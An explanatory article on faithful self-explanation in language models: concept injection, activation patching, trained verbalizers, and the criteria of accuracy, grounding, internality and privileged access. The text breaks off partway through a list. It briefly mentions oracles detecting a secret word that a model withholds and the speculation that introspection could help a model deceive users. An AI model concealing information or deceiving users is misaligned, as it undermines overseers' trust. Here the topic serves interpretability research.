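# Faithful self-explanation of internal states in language models, and how to control for what the model already knows

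## How can a language model put one of its own internal states into words?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes many numbers as it turns input into output, and since about 2024 researchers have been trying to get models to describe in ordinary sentences what some of those numbers stand for. Such a description is a self-explanation, a model's account in natural language of its own internal state or of what drove its output. Self-explanations are appealing because people cannot read the numbers directly, and because a sentence can report something nobody thought to ask about. The older tool, a small classifier called a probe, can only test for something chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative.

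Language models can write sensible sentences about almost anything, so a model's description of its internal state may be correct, detailed and convincing but depend very little on the numbers that make up that state. To understand how this happens, we need to know what those numbers are and how they affect the words the model writes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector of the same length at every token position. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers. "Internal state" means either the activations themselves or a direction or feature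 that researchers find in them.

A layer adds to what is already there and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the vector after layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ), where h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}).

The running total is called the residual stream. The attention part mostly moves information from one token position to another. The MLP part, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms the information there and often adds facts learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

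Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector or swap one in partway through the model, and the remaining layers will process the result. Those layers still hold much of the model's factual knowledge. If someone inserts a vector for volcanoes at layer 3, the MLPs in later layers can retrieve related information, such as the concept of magma.

### How a direction comes to stand for a concept

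A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the individual numbers in an activation are poor units of meaning. The usual working assumption is that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If φ is such a direction, the projection φᵀh roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation and list many counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that works need not be the only place where the model represents the concept.

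The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract averages. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) took 50 random words, gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." for each, recorded the activation on the last token before the reply, and subtracted the mean activation over other words. For a volcano that gives

v_volcano = h("Tell me about volcanoes.") − mean over other words w of h("Tell me about w.").

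The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as being short requests that the model is about to answer. The remainder should be specific to volcanoes, but with only one volcano prompt it can also reflect quirks of that prompt's wording. A more general version averages the activations over many examples with the concept and subtracts the average over many examples without it. The result is a concept vector, v. The experimenter then replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

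In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 49,637 Wikipedia article titles at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and paired each vector with about 15 to 20 machine-written descriptions of its topic. Vectors of this kind are convenient for testing because whoever builds one, such as v_volcano, already knows the right answer from the word in the prompt.

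Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, start without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz with almost all of z equal to zero. The standard training loss is ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. Researchers treat each column of D, which is a direction in activation space, as a candidate feature of the model. Published dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B have about 32,000 or 131,000 entries, far more than the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

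These entries are numbered but have no names. An automated pipeline names each one by collecting the passages on which the feature responds most strongly and inferring what they share. A feature that responds to accounts of Etna, lava fields and flights cancelled because of ash might get the label "volcanic eruptions". That label is a hypothesis drawn from text the feature responds to, so it is less reliable as a reference answer than the word in a prompt. The rest of the example uses v_volcano as the state and "volcanoes, magma, eruptions, ash" as the hoped-for description.

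### Asking in plain language

A user can ask a language model what it is processing. If the model has just read a page about volcanoes, it will very likely answer "volcanoes", but it could get that answer from the page alone, which is still in its context. Experimenters therefore leave the concept out of the text and add its concept vector to the model's activations while it answers, a procedure known as concept injection.

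*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the set-up to the model and then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The input is this text plus a vector, which the main experiments inject into Google's Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4. The method uses no extra training. The model replies in ordinary text, and a second language model grades whether the reply reports an injection and whether it names the right concept.

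A correct name is weak evidence that the model has assessed its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that if one adds a "bread" direction in a late layer, the model can unsurprisingly output the token "bread". The direction raises the probability of that word by the same arithmetic as it would in a recipe or a poem. With v_volcano, the word "volcanoes" in the reply does depend on the state, but the direction may have made that word more likely without the model assessing its state at all. Once the reply contains "volcanoes", any model trained on text about geology can easily follow it with "magma".

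### Patching the vector into a prompt

Patching copies an internal state from the original text into a prompt that has a placeholder for it. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) builds on the observation that models can repeat or summarise a message without special training, and puts an activation where the message would be. The method runs the model twice. In the first pass, the model processes the original text and the experimenter saves one activation. In the second, the model processes an interpretation prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a meaningless placeholder token. The experimenter overwrites the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with the saved one, and the model writes its continuation as usual, with its weights unchanged. In most of their experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Chen and colleagues repeated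 the placeholder five times and overwrote it at layer 3.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, arrived at much the same idea at about the same time and gave it a more general form. They distinguish a source, where the activation comes from (a prompt, a token position, a model, a layer), from a target, where it goes (another prompt, position, model and layer). Between the two sits an optional function f that transforms the vector. The steps are then:

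1. Run the source model on the source prompt and take the activation h.
2. Apply f to h, or leave it alone.
3. Run the target model on the target prompt up to the target layer.
4. Replace the activation at the target position with f(h), and let the computation continue.

The kind of answer depends on the target prompt. A prompt made of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?") encourages the model to name what the activation in place of "?" represents, while "Tell me facts about X", with the activation in place of X, encourages a longer account. In one example, the source text contains "Alexander the Great" and the activation comes from the name's last token. Activations from successive layers at that token yield first "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and finally "Alexander the Great". The input text is the same throughout, so the change in the answers has to come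 from the activation. This is decent evidence that patching extracts some information from the activation, but weaker evidence that any particular fact the model gives after the name came from there.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Moving the activation to a new prompt guarantees that no further information from the source prompt enters. But the layers above the patch can still add information, so the method only shows that something can be decoded from the activation with the help of later computation. For example, if X in their prompt "The capital of X is" holds an activation for France and the model outputs "Paris", the activation may have contained the capital, or it may have contained only the country, with a later layer looking up the capital. They also report that a stronger target model (Vicuna 13B instead of 7B) makes the descriptions more expressive, which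 is useful in practice but doesn't add information to the activation being described.

Chen and colleagues met the same difficulty inside a single sentence. Given the output "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", does the activation hold the whole statement, or only "Mount Everest", with the rest following because models tend to keep writing? Their answer is a relevancy score for each word t_i of the description:

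score(t_i) = P(t_i | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier words).

The first probability comes from a run with the activation in place of the placeholder, and the second from a run with the placeholder unchanged. Suppose the description begins with "volcanoes", which has a probability of 0.6 with v_volcano inserted and almost zero without it. The score is about 0.6, so the word depends on the vector. Once "volcanoes" is written, the model might give "magma" a probability of 0.30 with the vector and 0.28 without it, for a score of 0.02. These numbers are made up to illustrate the expected pattern. A low score shows only that the model didn't need the vector to write the word; the vector may still contain information about magma.

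Untrained patching often fails. The model never saw foreign activations in its token slots while it was learning, and its behaviour depends heavily on the size of the inserted vector. Pepper and colleagues used untrained patching as their baseline on the Wikipedia vectors, which are built just like v_volcano. They compared each description with the stored descriptions of all the topics and counted how often the right topic was the closest match. It was closest for 0.04% of the vectors at one fixed scale, and for 1.3% with six attempts at different scales. The output "volcanoes, magma, eruptions, ash" is therefore optimistic for untrained patching, which more typically produces fluent text about another subject. Adding a small trained adapter between the vector and the model raises the match rate above 90%.

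The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) patched averaged activations from scientific documents into Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Given a prompt requesting the document's topic, the model responded that the document was empty. When the prompt only introduced a scientific abstract and left the model to continue the text, the outputs contained topic information, although 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. A failed description is therefore poor evidence that the state lacks the information.

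### Training a verbalizer

If the model is bad at reading activations because it never learned to, the natural solution is to train it. The verbalizer is the model, or trained copy of a model, that receives activations and describes them in words. In the patching methods above, it is usually the original model, unchanged. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training it instead. They named the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations LatentQA, and the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

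Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. In one example from Barez and colleagues, the target model (the one under study) reads a control prompt: "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris." The experimenter stores the model's activations. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer is that they briefly highlight a sense of self-assured victory. The verbalizer receives the activations and the question but not the control prompt, and training adjusts its weights to make the answer more likely.

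A volcano version might have the control prompt "Work a volcano into your next reply", the question "What will the assistant bring up?" and the answer "A volcano, perhaps with magma or ash". An off-the-shelf language model writes all three from text alone, without using any activations. The stored answer therefore draws on that model's knowledge of volcanoes, and the verbalizer gets credit for "magma" whether or not anything in the activations corresponds to magma.

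LIT also uses more of the target model's activations than patching does. SelfIE and Patchscopes give the verbalizer the activation of a single token, while LIT gives it the activations of every input token, all from one layer (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). Part of this extra information is a fairly complete trace of the input text.

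Early verbalizers of this sort had narrow tasks, such as labelling sparse autoencoder features or describing what a model believes about its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a verbalizer, called an activation oracle, on more varied data so that it could answer arbitrary questions, and tested it on tasks very unlike those in its training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training recipe, which mixes the LatentQA conversations with yes-or-no classification tasks and practice at predicting the tokens before or after a stretch of activations. The experimenter adds the activations to the verbalizer's own after its second layer, rescaling them to match in size and overwriting nothing. A user can then ask a question and get an answer in ordinary language.

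The answers are still unreliable. Oracles invent details or give answers too general to be wrong. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the LatentQA questions encourage both, because the answer to a very specific question about a complicated prompt may not be retrievable from the activations, in which case the oracle can only learn to guess. They replaced these questions with data built from the target model's own written reasoning. A language model splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. Together with a better choice of layers and stronger injection, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, but they say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. They expect natural language autoencoders, a newer,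 related method that learns to explain activations without any stored answers, to do better eventually.

A simple fix in the same work is to ask the oracle ten times and keep only the answers on which most samples agree. In a test where the target model withholds a secret word, accuracy was 46.6% over all answers. Requiring 80% agreement raised it to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the items. This filter helps with the secret word, which the oracle can't get from its own training. It wouldn't help with "magma", because once the oracle has settled on volcanoes, all ten samples will draw on the same training and agree about magma.

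### Where the words can come from

All of these methods leave an experimenter with a piece of text and several candidate explanations for it.

The words may come from the state, which is the desired case. The model then describes v_volcano differently from the vector for glaciers because the two vectors differ.

The answers may come from the input text. With plain questioning, that text may still be in the context. With LIT, the activations of all tokens may preserve it well enough for the verbalizer to recover "Tell me about volcanoes" and answer from that, which is called text inversion. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a person named Alice and the question of which country she comes from. The target model's activations may contain the country, or they may contain little more than her name. In the second case, a verbalizer with its own knowledge of Alice fills in the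 country, so the answer reflects that knowledge regardless of what the target model represented.

That second possibility involves general knowledge, which is what a model has learned about the world and can state without using the internal state it is explaining. In the volcano example, general knowledge easily accounts for three of the four words.

Some answers are guesses. When Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on text-based games, the model had to choose between two possible conditions of an object. It chose correctly roughly 60 to 80% of the time, where random guessing would get 50%. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which scores fairly well on any test where "No" is usually right. A vague description such as "a natural phenomenon" can also score well on open questions, because it fits many things, including volcanoes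 and glaciers.

For a vector that carries a topic and nothing more, one can write the mixture down:

P(description | v) = Σ_c P(c | v) · P(description | c),

where c runs over the possible topics. The first factor is the chance of settling on topic c given the vector, and only here does the state do any work. The second is the chance that the model writes this description once it has the topic, and a model that merely read the word "volcano" in a prompt could supply the same thing. The first factor also needs surprisingly little information. Picking one title out of Pepper and colleagues' 49,637 takes at most log₂ 49,637 ≈ 15.6 bits, less than two bytes, and a paragraph about volcanoes needs no more from the vector than a single word does.

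Real activations may well encode more than a topic. One from a passage about the burial of Pompeii might represent ash specifically, and a verbalizer that mentions ash would then be reporting something it read from the activation. But it could also produce the same description, "volcanoes, magma, eruptions, ash", from an activation that encodes only the topic of volcanoes, by adding the details from general knowledge. A grader who gives the description full marks is therefore scoring the reading and the general knowledge together. Patching the same vector into a larger model may add "pyroclastic flow" and "subduction zone" to the description and raise its score, even though the vector's contents haven't changed.

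## What would make a self-explanation faithful?

A grader who gives full marks to "volcanoes, magma, eruptions, ash" has judged that it describes volcanoes well, which doesn't establish that it faithfully describes v_volcano. Some of the standards of faithfulness researchers have proposed are very easy to meet, while the strictest is so demanding that nobody has a direct test for it. Much of the argument over whether language models can "introspect" is about which of these standards the word implies.

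### Plausible and faithful explanations

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates verbalizers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that has learned from textual explanations to write a justification for each decision. Its output will look like a good explanation, but nothing in its training guarantees that the output reflects how the system decided. They worry about cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation with it, and assumes this was the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge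 has no reason to distrust it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges shouldn't grade faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the more plausible highlights accompany correct answers, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

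They also reject reference answers that people supply, because these reflect what people think the model should be doing. Concept vectors partly avoid this problem, since the reference answer comes from how the experimenter built the vector. But v_volcano comes from a single prompt, and its direction might represent something broader, such as natural disasters. A grader using the label "volcanoes" would then mark down the answer "natural disasters", even though it is more faithful than the label.

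The older definition also needs adjusting because it concerns decisions, and a concept vector isn't a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without defending them, several assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. This is wrong for internal states. Two models could both answer "Etna" to a quiz question, one with an activation that mainly represents Sicily and the other with one that mainly represents volcanoes. Faithful descriptions of those activations should differ even though the answers are the same.

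Their other main point also applies well to self-explanation. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input where it departs from what the model did. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which could vary with the model, the task or the region of inputs. Four words can't capture everything in a vector of 4,096 numbers, but it is reasonable to require that any claim in those words match the state and depend on it.

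### Why accuracy is not enough

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, gives a more specific set of four criteria for introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

Accuracy means that the description is true of the state. Models often fail this test by claiming knowledge they lack or denying knowledge they have, and they can misdescribe how they do calculations. But an accurate description does little to show that the model read the state. Suppose an experimenter collects 100 activations from travel articles about Sicily, and 70 of them represent Etna (the numbers are invented). A model given the topic but no activations can answer "a volcano" every time and be right 70 times. Adding "magma, eruptions, ash" would make its answers look more impressive, and they would still be right about those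 70 times. The answers would be the same if the experimenter replaced every activation with random numbers.

One accurate description can't establish faithfulness, because faithfulness also depends on what the description would have been if the state had been different. Accuracy across many different states is better evidence, since a fixed answer can't correctly describe both a state about volcanoes and a state about glaciers. But if the states come from texts the model can see, it can describe them all correctly just by reading the texts.

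A model can describe itself accurately without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because developers trained it to say so.

### Grounding and the causal account

Lindsey's second criterion, grounding, deals with the lucky or well-informed guess. The description must causally depend on the aspect of the state that it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. If d(h) is the model's description when its activation is h, grounding for the volcano case means roughly that

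- d(h + αv_volcano) mentions volcanoes,
- d(h) does not, and
- d(h + αv_glacier) mentions glaciers.

Concept injection is useful because it lets an experimenter make these changes without changing the text. A grounded explanation can still be inaccurate, though. A model would be perfectly grounded but always wrong if it said "glaciers" whenever it received the volcano vector and "volcanoes" whenever it received the glacier vector.

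Accuracy and grounding together come close to the definition of introspection that Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require introspection to be immediate or to give a privileged view of one's own mind, two traditional but disputed features of human introspection. On some philosophical accounts, human introspection lacks these features too, and people work out their own mental states with the same reasoning they apply to others.

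Comșa and Shanahan test the definition on two examples. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants, then described its creative process in six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which is impossible. Other parts of the account can be read more charitably. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics, and the rhyme scheme of the opening lines did influence the later ones. They nevertheless reject the whole report as introspection, because by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how people talk about writing.

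The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. If z_i is the model's score for token i, the program picks that token with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. A low T favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T gives unlikely ones more of a chance. People have no such setting, so a model can't get the right answer by copying human introspective reports. Asked directly, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5 it wrote a plain statement about the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". These are illustrations, chosen to clarify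 a concept, and they say nothing about how often the model gets it right. But they do show the causal chain that the definition asks for: the temperature affects the sentence, the model reasons about the sentence, and the reasoning produces the report.

### Internality and privileged access

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) has a comparison that explains why many people will feel that this isn't introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person reads it and reports a fever. The report is accurate, and the fever caused it through the thermometer, so it satisfies the lightweight definition. But the person has only read an instrument that anyone else in the room could have read.

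Lindsey's third criterion, internality, excludes such cases by requiring that the state's influence on the description not pass through the model's own sampled output. A model fails this criterion when it notices that someone has jailbroken it because its earlier replies look strange, or realises after a few sentences that it keeps returning to one subject. Lindsey regards this ability as useful but lacking the private quality that people associate with introspection. The failure can also happen in the middle of a reply, as in one of his trials where the model denied any injected thought, wrote "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection.

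An ordinary language model can hardly avoid this route when it reports its temperature. Temperature acts after the last layer, when the program picks a token, so it affects the model's later computation only through the tokens already chosen.

Song and colleagues define introspection by the advantage it gives rather than by how it works. It is any process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes. This advantage is privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger: you know that you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour, as someone else would.

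They ran two studies to show that the distinction matters. In the first, they asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The actual temperature ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. This result is also a problem for the causal account by its own standard, because the wording of the request influenced the report far more than the temperature did.

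In the second study, models judged either their own temperature after writing a sentence or the temperature behind a sentence they were given with its prompt. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models had no advantage on their own temperature. In principle they could have had one, because a model can compare each token with its own prediction for that position, while another model can only estimate that prediction. Song and colleagues found no sign that the models did this. The study is a good counterexample to the lightweight definition, but it is small and covers a single, rather peculiar quantity, so it is weak evidence about states present in the activations.

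A self-report can be internal without the model having privileged access. Suppose a model has just read a page about volcanoes and reports that it is processing something about volcanoes. The report may come straight from its activations, which would make it internal. But anyone who has the page could say the same thing, so the model has no privileged access.

The weak point of the privileged-access definition is that it doesn't fully specify what the third party may know or do. If third parties may download and run the model, they can repeat all of its computations with the same amount of compute, so no model would ever have privileged access to anything. Song and colleagues limit the comparison to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation", but they don't settle what counts as special knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a case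 where whether the model has privileged access depends on how the third party is defined. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, such as the features of a flat, and the model could then report those weights with moderate accuracy. An observer who sees only the conversation in which the model reports the weights can't know them, but one who may also ask the model for many decisions can estimate them, as the experimenters did to check the reports.

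Any claim that a model has privileged access therefore has to specify which observer the model is being compared with. With concept injection, the natural observer sees the whole prompt but not the activations. Since nothing in the prompt reveals which vector the experimenter added, the model has information that this observer lacks. For this reason, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) counts Lindsey's experiments as a demonstration of privileged access, and Singh and colleagues agree that the design guarantees it.

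### Does the model represent its own state?

As with the "bread" direction, an injected vector can make a model say a word without the model assessing its own state. In Lindsey's example, someone stimulates neurons that push the model towards the word "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word. The answer is accurate and depends on the stimulation, whose influence didn't pass through the model's earlier output, but his fourth criterion is meant to exclude it. That criterion requires the description to derive from a metacognitive representation, which here means an internal representation of "a thought about love" and not just a tendency to say "love".

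Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for such representations. He asks the model whether it detects an unexpected thought. Injecting a volcano vector makes the word "volcanoes" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with the answer "yes". If the model says "yes" after an injection and "no" without one, Lindsey thinks it must in some way have registered that something was going on.

Singh and colleagues think this inference fails. They accept that introspection requires privileged access, but say it also requires second-order computation, meaning states that represent the model's other states, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". They argue that privileged access can't be sufficient because everything a language model does is a computation over its own activations. For example, a model uses its internal states to classify a film review as positive, but nobody concludes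 that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

Their analogy is reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding two numbers. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values. It can find that a variable called "total" exists and holds a whole number, and choose its next step accordingly. Language models always use their activations, and the question is whether they ever represent facts about those activations as well.

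Accurate reports don't settle this, as a very simple rule shows:

if ‖h‖ > τ, print "my activations were altered".

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector and τ is a fixed threshold. Adding a large vector tends to make the activation longer, so the rule could detect injections reliably. It is accurate, internal and causally connected to the state, and it uses information that a reader of the prompt doesn't have. It would also pass Lindsey's yes-or-no test. Yet the rule only compares a length with a threshold, without representing that length as a fact about the model's own processing.

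The rule doesn't name the concept, but it could if we added only a lookup. It would print "I detect an injected thought about", followed by the word whose direction has the largest projection on h. It would then answer "volcanoes" for v_volcano and "glaciers" for v_glacier.

Lindsey could reply that he asks for less than it seems. He allows that the model's recognition may capture only one property of the injected thought, such as its being unusual in the context, and a length detector arguably captures something like that. The disagreement is then largely about what it takes for one state to be about another, which philosophers haven't settled. Singh and colleagues leave that question open and borrow an argument from the philosopher William Ramsey, who holds that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain would. The metal strip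 in a thermostat bends with temperature, but saying that it represents temperature explains little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

Singh and colleagues list evidence that would make the stronger reading more credible. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it as information about the model, for instance by making the model hedge its answers. It should also not depend solely on its usual cue. A supposed injection detector should not respond when the activation is long for reasons other than an injection, and it should still respond to an injection that leaves the length unchanged. None of this would be conclusive. They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, and that even passing their stricter version of the injection experiment wouldn't demonstrate it.

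### The volcano answer under each criterion

Suppose an experimenter injects v_volcano, nothing in the prompt mentions volcanoes, and the model replies "volcanoes, magma, eruptions, ash". The first word and the other three differ greatly in faithfulness.

| Criterion | What it rules out | "volcanoes" | "magma, eruptions, ash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Answers that strike people as wrong or senseless | Passes | Passes |
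| Accurate | False claims about the state | Passes, if the vector really stands for the word in its prompt | Unknown: true of volcanoes, but perhaps not of anything in the vector |
| Grounded | Stock answers and well-informed guesses | Passes if the word disappears without the vector and changes with a different one | Depends on the vector through "volcanoes"; any further dependence needs its own test |
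| Internal | Inference from the model's own earlier output | Passes, because it comes first | Fails if the model inferred these words from "volcanoes" |
| Privileged access | Anything an outsider could work out as reliably and cheaply | Passes against an observer who sees only the prompt; may fail against one who can read the vector | Fails if anyone who knows the first word could add them |
| Metacognitive or second-order | Direct translation of the state into words, and threshold rules | Not shown | Not shown |

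The last column would look better if the experimenter had two volcano vectors, one from passages about lava and one from passages about ash clouds, and the details in the model's description changed to match the vector used. The table also shows why a longer description can easily be less faithful than a short one. Each added detail is another claim about the state, and a model that knows about volcanoes can add many details that readers wouldn't think to question.

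### Is a functional sense enough?

One could reasonably respond that the argument about second-order states doesn't matter much in practice, because someone who wants to find out what a model is computing needs descriptions that are right and that change when the computation changes. Lindsey describes the ability he tests as functional and says it may not have the philosophical significance of human introspection, but he still expects it to have practical consequences. Models that can give grounded answers about their reasoning would be more transparent to users, though the same ability might, more speculatively, help a model deceive them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes through his four criteria and claims support for a "functional metacognitive interpretation", in which the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to report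 it before answering. Singh and colleagues concede that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, but object that phrases like "introspective awareness" invite readers to conclude more.

For explaining internal states, the functional view seems right. A description of v_volcano can depend on the vector and match it without the model representing the vector as its own. Patching is the clearest case. Lindsey says that methods such as SelfIE and Patchscopes use a model's access to its internal states but not its introspective awareness, because in a sense they trick the model into analysing a state without knowing that it is doing so. This means they can't serve as evidence of awareness, but it doesn't affect whether their descriptions are faithful.

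Privileged access isn't necessary for faithfulness either. If a second model reads v_volcano and also answers "volcanoes", the first model's answer is no less faithful, but the first model is no longer a better source than the second. Song and colleagues would say this is what matters in practice, since there is no reason to ask a model about itself if its self-report is no better than an external evaluator's answer.

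The threshold rule is still flawed under the functional view. It works as long as only injections make activations long, but it raises a false alarm when an unusual prompt has the same effect. Singh and colleagues ask, in part, that a report track the state it mentions and ignore things that merely tend to accompany it. A user would care about false alarms regardless of any theory of representation, so wanting a report to be useful already implies this requirement. Ordinary experiments can test whether a report meets it.

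### When is an explanation still the model's own?

We have assumed so far that a single model is explaining itself. In most of the methods, this is only approximately true.

The strictest arrangement is a model with frozen weights reading its own activation, as in SelfIE, so that the same weights produce both the activation and the words. Even here, the experimenter has moved the activation to a layer and a prompt where the model would never have put it. Comșa and Shanahan also question whether the speaker stays the same across a conversation. A language model's only memory of a conversation is the text in its context window, so a different model can take over and continue as if it had been the speaker throughout. They therefore accept as introspective only reports that the model gives within a single response, which they treat as the act of one entity.

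The next case is a frozen model with a small trained adapter, like the one Pepper and colleagues placed between their Wikipedia vectors and Llama-3.1-8B. The original weights still generate the description, so whatever the model adds about magma comes from its own general knowledge. But the adapter learned how to present a vector to the model from thousands of labelled examples, so its training is partly responsible for getting from the vector to "volcanoes".

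A fine-tuned copy is a larger departure. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, keep the target model fixed and train a copy of it to describe the target's features, along with the effects of changing its activations or its input. They say openly that this "does not constitute self-explanation in the strictest sense", because training changes what the copy outputs, and that they use the term "self-explaining" in a looser sense. Their reason is practical: they would rather explain existing pretrained models than insist that explainer and target be identical. The training minimises

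−log p(E = T(M, q) | q),

where M is the target model, q is a question about it, and T(M, q) is the answer that some outside interpretability procedure gives. For features, that answer is a label from an automated pipeline of the kind that names sparse autoencoder entries. The copy can reduce this loss by reading the vector better, but also by learning what such labels usually look like. Singh and colleagues have a related reservation about fine-tuning in general: it may install a mechanism for the task that the original model didn't have, in which case success shows what a model can learn and not what it could already do.

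In the last arrangement, a different model explains the target's vectors, using a learned projection if its own vectors have a different length. The difference between a copy and another model is a matter of degree. Li, Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a close relative of their target Llama-3.1-8B, described the target's features about as well as a copy of the target did. Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage of trained copies over less similar models to the architecture, since a model's layers already work in the space of its own vectors, while another model first has to learn a translation.

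Any of the four arrangements may give a faithful answer if the question is only what v_volcano stands for, and calling that answer a "self-explanation" is imprecise but harmless. But if the question is what a deployed model can tell its users about itself, an answer from a fine-tuned copy comes from a different system, however similar. Li, Guo and colleagues are cautious even about the first use. They see trained explanations as a quick way to investigate a model's internals and say that people must always validate them with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

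## How can one check a description of an internal state?

Rigorously validating a single explanation takes a lot of human effort, and a researcher comparing two methods may have thousands of descriptions to grade. Most work therefore relies on scores that a program can compute. Each score compares the description with a label, the texts that activate a feature, a list of topics, the activation itself, or the model's behaviour. All of them measure something narrower than faithfulness, and for each, one can fairly easily think of a description that scores well but is wrong about the state.

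### Comparing the description with a known label

An experimenter who built v_volcano knows the correct label for it, and can have a second language model judge whether the description "volcanoes, magma, eruptions, ash" matches that label. This check takes little effort and tests accuracy directly, as long as the label is right for the state. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the label is a language model's guess, so a perfect match may only mean that two language models produced the same guess.

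A description's score can also depend on the judge's general knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe the activations of models that keep a secret word. A judge reads each description and guesses three words, and the description passes if the secret is among them. If a description mentions sails, a captain and a harbour, a competent judge will guess "ship" even though the word never appears. This is still a reasonable test of usefulness, because an auditor would make the same inference.

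### Writing text from the description

Sparse autoencoder features allow a check without any label, because anyone who has the model can run new text through it and see whether the feature activates. Generation scoring works as follows:

1. A language model reads the description and writes several passages that fit it.
2. The target model processes those passages.
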